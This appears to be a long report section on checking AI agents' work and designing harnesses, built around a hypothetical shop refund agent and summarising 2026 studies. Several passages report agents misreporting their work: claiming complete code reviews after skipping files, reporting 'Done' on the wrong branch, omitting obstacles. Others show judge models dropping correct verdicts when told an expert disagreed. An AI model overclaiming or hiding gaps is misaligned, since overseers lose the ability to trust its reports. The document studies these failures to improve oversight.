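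A team can also test a specification on examples before trying to prove that code meets it. Suppose the shop specifies only that no refund exceeds what the customer paid for the order. A program that never issues a refund meets this requirement, so the shop would have to add that every approved request receives the right amount. It could then prove that its payment code handles every possible order correctly. The proof would not catch the look-up tool returning the wrong order, though, because it covers only the payment code.

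## Using language models to check agents

A language model has to check an agent's work when no record, test or proof can settle the question and staff can't read every case. For example, the shop's order database can confirm that a toaster cost $85, but someone has to read the customer's message to see that it was about a kettle. Reading is also needed to decide whether an email answers a customer's question, or whether a report on last month's refunds supports its conclusion.

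The agent can review its own work before it acts, or a second model can judge the result. A judge can go through the trajectory step by step to find where the run went wrong. The agent can also state its confidence, so that the harness can send doubtful cases to a person.

### Self-correction

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) traces self-review in agents to two methods from 2023. In Reflexion, an agent writes notes on what went wrong in one attempt and reads them before the next. In Self-Refine, a single model writes, criticises and revises an answer. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models reconsidering their reasoning without outside information did not improve, and sometimes got worse.

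When a language model revises its answer, it can correct a mistake or introduce one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both outcomes in 29 open-weight models on reading, arithmetic and causal questions. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. On the reading questions, for example, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but made 159 right answers wrong.

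Revising its answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on arithmetic by 25.5 percentage points, because only 17% were right to begin with. The model repaired 35% of its wrong answers and broke 19% of its right ones. At those rates, a model that started with more than 65% right would lose accuracy by revising, because it would break more answers than it repaired.

Zhang's models answered single questions, but agents also seem to review their own work poorly. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents add features to a program in successive stages. After a failed stage, the agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Passing their own tests was a poor predictor of whether their code would pass the hidden tests.

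### Catching the first mistake in a long run

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on command-line, coding and biological data-analysis tasks. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision to change something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. Language models then read the agent's later reasoning and recorded whether the agent ever acknowledged the mistake.

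In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. Agents caught the mistake without an error message or other prompt in only about one run in seven. They failed the task in 69.5% of all the runs with a first mistake.

Noticing the mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. On coding tasks, they recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. On command-line tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they hadn't. Rahman and colleagues think feedback explains the difference between the two kinds of task, since a failing software test exposes a bug and a passing one confirms the repair. They call the detection and recovery figures directional because the samples were smaller than those for their other results.

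An agent can detect that something is wrong and still misidentify the error, so *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures the abilities to detect, locate and correct an error.

### How well a second model finds the mistake

Rahman and colleagues also had six models judge runs. The table shows how often four of them flagged failed runs and how often they flagged correct ones. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

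| Judge | Coding, failed runs flagged | Coding, correct runs flagged | Command line, failed runs flagged | Command line, correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |

The usual summary score, F1, hides these false alarms. F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flags that are correct. Three-quarters of the command-line runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%, and the best of the six judges scored 88%. On coding, flagging every run would score 68%, and the best judge scored 70%.

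Finding the exact step where a run first went wrong was harder. The best judge did so in 27% of failed coding runs and 32% of failed command-line runs. About half of the best judges' answers were within three steps of the first mistake. That may be close enough for a developer reading the log, but not for a harness that has to undo the right step.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on the labelled runs and used it to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on 89 command-line tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on coding and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biology. Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, gave 84.3% success on the command-line tasks. The study did not test whether an agent recovers when told about its mistake during the run, which would be a natural next experiment.

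Most of Scout's training examples came from command-line work, which may explain why it helped most with that work. The method works only when the harness can discard the attempts that aren't chosen, so it would not suit tasks like issuing refunds.

### Agents overstate what they have done

A judge uses the least compute when it reads only the agent's final report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such reports are accurate. They gave 12 models five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service, and asked the agents to explain what they had covered. Each job's files fit within every model's context window. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs.

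For each file, software checked whether the logs contained at least one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The two groups together made up between 59% (Claude Opus 5) and 96% (GPT-5.6 Luna) of a model's incomplete runs.

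Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, which show what these reports can conceal.

| Files read and what the agent reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

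In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate to subagents increased the share of runs that covered every file. But when the review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports didn't say so, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because smaller collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work.

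False reports also occur when an agent has done most of the job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of the false claims it examined overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to a different branch from the one its user had asked it to update.

OpenAI reported a similar problem in November 2026 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

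Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because a grader who sees only the report cannot tell whether the agent did the work. They did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a shop that relies only on the agent's report of "return received" has not verified that the return arrived.

### What the checker reads

A judge that sees only the agent's summary can find contradictions in it, but can't tell whether a consistent summary is true. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, measured how much access to other evidence helps. They turned runs by a personal-assistant agent into 637 pairs, each with a faulty and a clean version. Every checker in the table used GPT-5.6 Sol.

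| Checker | Evidence besides the final reply | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | None | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric | Trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | Final state of files and records | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf | Final state and trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 97% | 2% |

When given only the agent's reply, Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. In Sauron, which Sanayei and colleagues built, one model investigates and submits each finding with a pointer to its source. In a second stage, the harness retrieves that source, and ordinary code or a separate model call checks whether it supports the finding. Sauron bases its verdict only on confirmed findings.

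The test favours checkers that read the trajectory, because many of the faults were visible only there. But some faults are visible only in the final state. If a tool reports that it has saved a file and the file hasn't changed, the trajectory still shows a success.

In 100 other runs, people had marked 2,586 requirements as met or unmet. Measured against these labels, the judge that read only the reply had an F1 of 0.65, Gandalf with the final state had 0.92, and Sauron had 0.96. Another checker scored only 0.52 even though it could read both the final state and the trajectory, so access to the evidence was not enough by itself. Sauron disagreed with the human labels 65 times, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to interpret the requirement rather than what the evidence showed.

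Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, found a smaller benefit on command-line tasks. They compared two ways of using GPT-5.6 Luna to choose among five attempts, on 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. Scoring the transcripts selected a passing attempt on 24 tasks, while running checks on the files each attempt had produced selected one on 30. The second figure is generous because it counts a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed.

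Their system also gives the model that writes the requirements only the original task, not the agent's account, so the agent cannot redefine success as "the provided tests pass". The system reports a requirement as not verified if no reliable check exists for it.

A stronger judge does not help if it lacks access to the evidence. In a pilot by Park and Choi, an agent described all 54 of its successive changes to a product as improvements, but measurements with simulated users showed no gain, or a loss, from 56% of them. A judge that read the full product text, each change and its own past verdicts did little better, since 44% of the changes it accepted had made the product worse. The judge made no false acceptances when the product itself contained the evidence of success.

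The harness can also hide the agent's answer from the model that checks it. In *VADE* (2026), a system for producing verified analyses, a second worker receives the question and the evidence but not the first worker's results, and derives them again. A third worker compares the two versions and checks the evidence again, because both may rest on the same false premise. In the shop, a second model could receive the customer's message and the full list of orders and decide what to refund without seeing the agent's answer of $85. It would have a good chance of choosing the kettle, although two models can still make the same mistake.

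### Biases that remain

Language models used as judges tend to favour models from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well agents handled customer complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to its own family. GPT-5 showed the smallest effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a model may prefer its own text because that text is better. Quality alone can't explain the complaint results, though, since each judge favoured a different family.

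Judges that compare two answers often prefer the one they read first and tend to rate long answers highly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes other errors that judges make when assessing trajectories, such as overlooking a call to a nonexistent tool or a wrong value passed to a real one.

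Even a judge with good evidence can defer to someone else's opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four models the full trajectory and tools for inspecting the result. They recorded each judge's majority verdict over three attempts, then repeated the test with a note in the instructions saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the judge marked the run as a failure even though it had confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly.

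In most of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. Both also reversed themselves more often in runs where they had investigated for longer. Telling a judge that a problem existed had much more effect than asking it to look for one. Judges reversed about one in ten correct verdicts even when the note's supposed writer admitted to only skimming the run. Some reversals may reflect ordinary variation between attempts, which taking the majority of three attempts reduces but does not eliminate.

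The shop should therefore keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's input. It should ask the judge "Does the product on the order match the one in the message?" without mentioning that another agent has already approved the refund.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

If an agent states its confidence, the harness can hold back the cases it is least sure about. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop *L* on average, a review costs *R*, and the reviewer catches every error. If the agent's confidence *c* equals its real chance of being right, a review is worthwhile when

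(1 − *c*)*L* > *R*.

If a wrong refund loses $60 and a review costs $3, staff should review every refund where the agent's confidence is below 95%. But if the agent reports 97% confidence and is right only 90% of the time, the harness will skip reviews that cost $3 each and would have saved $6 on average. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Kaddour and colleagues that found such overconfidence in agents on multi-step tasks.

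The ratings must also separate right decisions from wrong ones, which those of the most accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard barely did.

Zhang tested a related trigger, which sent doubtful answers back to the model instead of to a person. A classifier used the confidence and format of the first answer to decide whether to request a revision. On reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 80.8% of the time at first, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with the classifier. On causal questions, the classifier left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56%, although always revising would have raised it to 84%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the test examples were separate from those used to build the classifier.

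*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, so that it doesn't have to make up a verdict. The harness then needs a rule for handling that answer. In 14 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, an agent voiced uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", and nobody acted on it. For the refund agent, the harness could hold the payment whenever the judge answers "Unknown" and put the case in a staff queue with the customer's message and the order attached.

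## How the measures work together in deployed systems

Every safeguard adds model calls, delay, staff time or engineering work, so a company that deploys an agent has to choose a combination that fits within its budget and time limits.

### What builders do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of these choices in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use, though not everyone answered every question.

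In 68% of 60 systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows. For example, one agent that prepares requests for medical insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and the model decides only how to do each part. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox where automated tests checked each change before it reached production.

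Human review was also the most common check. Of 31 systems, 74% relied on it, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rules. Every interviewed team with a model judge combined it with human review. Some teams sent low-confidence answers to experts, who also read a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in live use.

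Two-thirds of 53 systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for a second check or a retry.

These figures come only from teams with a working agent, so they don't show which choices made the agents work. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and models have improved a lot since 2025, so step limits may be looser now.

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents in early 2026 and surveyed 80 more. Teams increasingly wrote their evaluation before building the agent and used it to guide each revision. Teams also reported that an agent's planning and tool use could change when the provider updated the model, even though the team had changed nothing. Some teams in the 2025 study kept an old model running beside the new one for this reason.

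### One team's attempts to fix an unreliable agent

Sharma and Hegde's *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* describes a Salesforce project that used an agent to reduce wasted computing capacity. Across the company, 86% of containers, the packages in which its software runs, used less than 20% of the processor capacity they had requested. The agent was supposed to find the setting that controlled each request and lower it. But several files could set the same value, and an override elsewhere often determined which one took effect.

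The team first added an instruction for every exception it found, which made the prompt longer but did not make the agent noticeably more reliable. It then used separate agents to explore the files, plan the change, write it and verify it. The same input could still produce different plans and changes, even with better models and reviewer agents.

Reliability improved once the team stopped using the model for the calculation. In the final design, one agent reads the files and produces a structured description of the settings. An ordinary optimisation program, which always gives the same answer for the same input, then calculates the new values. Another agent writes the change, which is accepted only if it compiles, builds and passes the validation scripts. The team also shortened the context by loading instructions only when the agent needed them.

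Sharma and Hegde give no success rates, so it is unclear from their account how much each change contributed. Their account suggests using ordinary code for every task it can handle. This lesson is narrower than "use fewer agents", because the final system still uses several.

### A small test of checks and planning

An ablation can show what each measure contributes by removing one component and rerunning the same tasks. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) compared five versions of an agent, all using the same small model (8 billion parameters), on five questions that each required linking four facts.

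| Version | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 |
| Checks in ordinary code | 10 | 8 |
| Checks and a planner | 10 | 1 |
| Checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 |

The plain agents kept calling tools until they hit a step limit or the provider's token limit. The checks tested, for example, whether an answer existed and was of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question. These checks produced eight of the nine recorded corrections without extra model calls for the checking itself.

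Afoud and Wu report that the checked agents' second attempts exactly repeated their first, so the sample is even smaller than it looks, and 8 out of 10 amounts to four questions out of five. The planner's single success doesn't fit that description. The checked agents also had loop controls, one of which blocked repeated identical calls. That control alone might have stopped the endless loops, so the experiment doesn't show that the checks caused the whole improvement.

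Planning did harm in two ways. It split a budget of twelve steps among four subtasks, leaving each only three, enough to search, read and answer once. It also let errors pass from one subtask to the next. In one plan, the third subtask was to find who had explored "the region" found by the second, but the second had returned a person. Each answer passed its own check, but no check compared the parts with one another. Afoud and Wu argue that planning failed because this check was missing, but they have not yet tested a planner that has it. In the last version, the judge rejected all five plans it saw, and the runs that went ahead without a plan produced all four correct answers.

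### Larger tests

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang et al., 2026) tested division and verification separately and together on 104 everyday tasks, such as revising a presentation. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Division into subtasks | 0.804 | 38.1 |
| Final check and repair | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

The final check raised the average score as much as division did, but added only a fifth as much time. Using both raised it by less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they fix some of the same failures. However, the check on its own led to repairs in only about four tasks. Even if each repair had raised a score from 0 to 1, the average would have risen by 3.8 points, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains part of the check's 3.3-point gain.

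Other measures help more in combination. *NavRSI* (2026) tested agents that followed written directions through simulated buildings. Feedback on actions and tracking of progress raised success by 2.5 percentage points, checks on arrival raised it by 1.7, and all of them together raised it by 6.7. When *NavRSI* added the components in sequence, the gain fell from 3.2 to 1.3 points with a survey of the surroundings on arrival and a check of the floor, then rose to 5.3 with a final audit. This fits Afoud and Wu's untested explanation for their planner's failure, that extra structure needs a matching check. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) similarly found that some versions of its harness that lacked one control module did worse than a plain agent.

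Keeping track of state often matters more than checking. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), removing state and context management lowered the score on desktop tasks by about 6 points out of 93, while removing the check after each action lowered the score by 2 points out of 49. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), saving state in files raised success on desktop tasks from 44.4% to 58.3%. Generating several candidate solutions on software tasks required five times as many agent calls and lowered success from 73.0% to 71.4%.

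Most of these differences could be due to chance. If two identical agents each attempt a different set of 100 tasks and succeed about 80% of the time, their scores will typically differ by about 6 points. Distinguishing a 3-point improvement from chance would take about 1,400 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) tested a reliability layer on only 12 tasks. The layer improved the result on one task, worsened it on two and used more tokens.

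Many harness components may be unnecessary. *SHarP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) disabled the parts of four harnesses one at a time, then removed those that seemed to matter least. The coding harness OpenHands answered 29% of GAIA questions correctly with all 27 optional parts, 35% with three, and 14% with none. The 35% is slightly inflated because it is the best result from several reduced versions. A customer-service harness kept most of its performance on τ²-bench with every optional part removed, but a harness for answering questions about scientific papers did best with all its parts. All the tests used the same open model.

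However, average success is a poor measure of safeguards against rare or severe errors. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) instead counted the specific errors that each component was meant to prevent. Removing the checks before each action in simulated science experiments raised the number of tasks with a targeted error from 0 to 30. Sixteen more tasks ended in a fatal mistake, and in 12 of them the mistake was an action that the check would have flagged.

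### The refund agent as a complete design

The shop knows the order of the work in advance, so it can use a fixed workflow for ordinary refunds. The requests are independent, so each gets a fresh context, and the harness keeps the list of finished requests and the running total.

| Stage | Done by | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the message and all the customer's orders | Code | 0 |
| Choose the order, the item and the reason | Model | 1 |
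| Make the same choice without seeing the first answer | Second model | 1 |
| Check the rules and calculate the amount | Code | 0 |
| Send the payment | Code | 0 |
| Write the email after the payment is confirmed | Model | 1 |

Fetching every order removes the fault that returned the toaster instead of the kettle. If one model still picks the toaster, the other may give a different answer. When the answers differ or either is "Unknown", the harness sends the case to staff with the message and orders attached. Code checks the 30-day limit, earlier refunds and the spending limit for the whole run, and takes the refund amount from the order database. A manager must approve any refund above $200, and the approval covers only that exact payment.

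Before issuing a refund, the harness saves the request and its idempotency key. After a timeout, it checks whether the refund went through, waits, and resends the saved request unchanged if necessary. If the outcome is still unclear shortly before the key expires, it passes the case to staff. It holds the email during all of these steps.

*Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components*, from Amazon Web Services, recommends giving each stage a fallback that takes over when errors rise, but it offers no measurements. A backup model could safely write the shop's emails, but the payment stage should stop instead, since a delayed refund does less harm than a wrong one.

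Some requests, such as exchanging one item and returning another, won't fit the workflow. For these, the shop can let an agent choose its own steps, using read-only tools, and have it write a recommendation for staff. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed uses this arrangement to investigate technical incidents.

The design would not reveal the missing rule about gift vouchers, because both models follow the same incomplete instructions. Staff should therefore read a random sample of accepted refunds. If 5% of accepted refunds involve vouchers, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one.

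Even with a second opinion, the fixed workflow takes three model calls for an ordinary request, compared with four in the original loop. If each call takes five seconds and the two choices run at the same time, the model calls take 10 seconds instead of 20. The other costs are engineering and staff time.

### Which measure to buy first

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 requests would lead to a wrong refund. Checks in code catch 40% of these errors and raise no false alarms. The second model costs 2 cents per request, catches half of the remaining errors and wrongly flags 3% of correct cases. A staff review costs $3 and finds every error. These rates are invented for illustration, and the costs leave out engineering time.

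| Measure, in the order added | Errors prevented | Added cost | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in code | 16 | $48 | $3 |
| Second model | 12 | $142 | $12 |
| Staff review of all remaining requests | 12 | $2,830 | $236 |

If an error costs $5, such as a wrong label on an order, only the checks in code are worth having. If it costs $60, the second model is also worth having. Reviewing everything makes sense only if an error costs more than $236 and reviewers pay attention. If they caught 14% of errors, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment on approvals, each error prevented would cost about $1,700.

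A spending limit is worth adding early even when ordinary errors cost little. Suppose that in one queue out of 500, a fault makes the agent pay $200 on all 40 requests. A $3,000 limit would reduce the total paid in that queue from $8,000 to $3,000, saving an average of $10 per queue. The limit interrupts fewer than 1% of normal queues, so even if each interruption took $30 of staff time, it would cost less than 30 cents per queue.

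### Whether stronger models make this structure unnecessary

Anthropic has removed parts of its harness as its models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so the harness restarted it with a fresh context and a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the engineer in charge dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, he also stopped dividing the work into short stages.

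The engineer kept the planner and the separate evaluator, which operates the finished program as a user would. But he had the evaluator check the program only at the end of the build instead of after every stage, and found it unnecessary for tasks the model already handled reliably. In an earlier test with Opus 4.5, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but only the harness produced a video game that responded to the player's controls. This evidence comes from a few projects and one engineer's judgement.

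Coding benchmarks seem to show the same trend. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports SWE-bench scores that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the change because the later range covers only three harnesses, while the earlier one covers at least six. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found in 72 runs that a harness helps most when the model leaves correctable errors. With stronger models, the harness must intervene more selectively to avoid breaking correct answers.

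A controlled comparison of harnesses suggests the opposite. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three harnesses with five models in 5,907 runs. Starace had publicly predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, and this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three, scoring 56% with a plain loop and 84% with separate planning, acting and rating roles. Agents in the two structured harnesses also made fewer tool calls, and on the harder questions they more often reached the right answer after a tool error.

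Starace's figures exclude runs affected by a software fault at the provider. With those runs counted as failures, the gap for Opus on the harder questions was 14 points. The plain loop also had different tools. All the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the harness may have supplied planning that current models do themselves. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) still found an advantage with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with higher token use, but could not determine whether it came from better organisation or more computation.

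Anthropic's experience and Starace's results are compatible if a harness helps mainly with tasks near the limit of what a model can do. Better models raise that limit, and users then give them harder tasks.

That explanation applies to measures that help the model do its task, such as planning stages, context resets and reminders to check, which a better model may not need. Other measures, such as narrow credentials, spending limits and protected backups, limit the damage an agent can do whatever the model outputs. In Li's sandbox, for example, a wrapper that checked before retrying barely helped the strongest models, but idempotency keys still prevented duplicates.

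Limits on damage also lose some value as errors become rarer, but they are often cheap enough to keep. If a better model made a tenth as many errors, the shop's second opinion would cost about $94 per error prevented. That is more than a typical $60 refund, so the shop should drop it. If the fault that drains a whole queue also became ten times rarer, the spending limit would still save $1 per queue and cost less than 30 cents. If the shop then let the better model issue refunds ten times as large, the average loss per queue from this fault without a spending limit would return to its original level.

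A team therefore has to retest its harness whenever the model changes. Anthropic's engineer first removed many components at once and couldn't tell which ones had mattered, so he switched to removing one at a time. When the component is there to limit damage, the test should include forbidden requests, because removing it may never lower the average success rate. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, judge agents mainly by the tasks they complete within the rules.

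A correct rule can fail when it uses outdated information. In one example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee silently changes the equipment's priority, and a later transfer that looks acceptable then breaks the company's policy. A stronger model doesn't fix a check that uses the old priority, so the team also has to retest its limits when a tool or a business rule changes.
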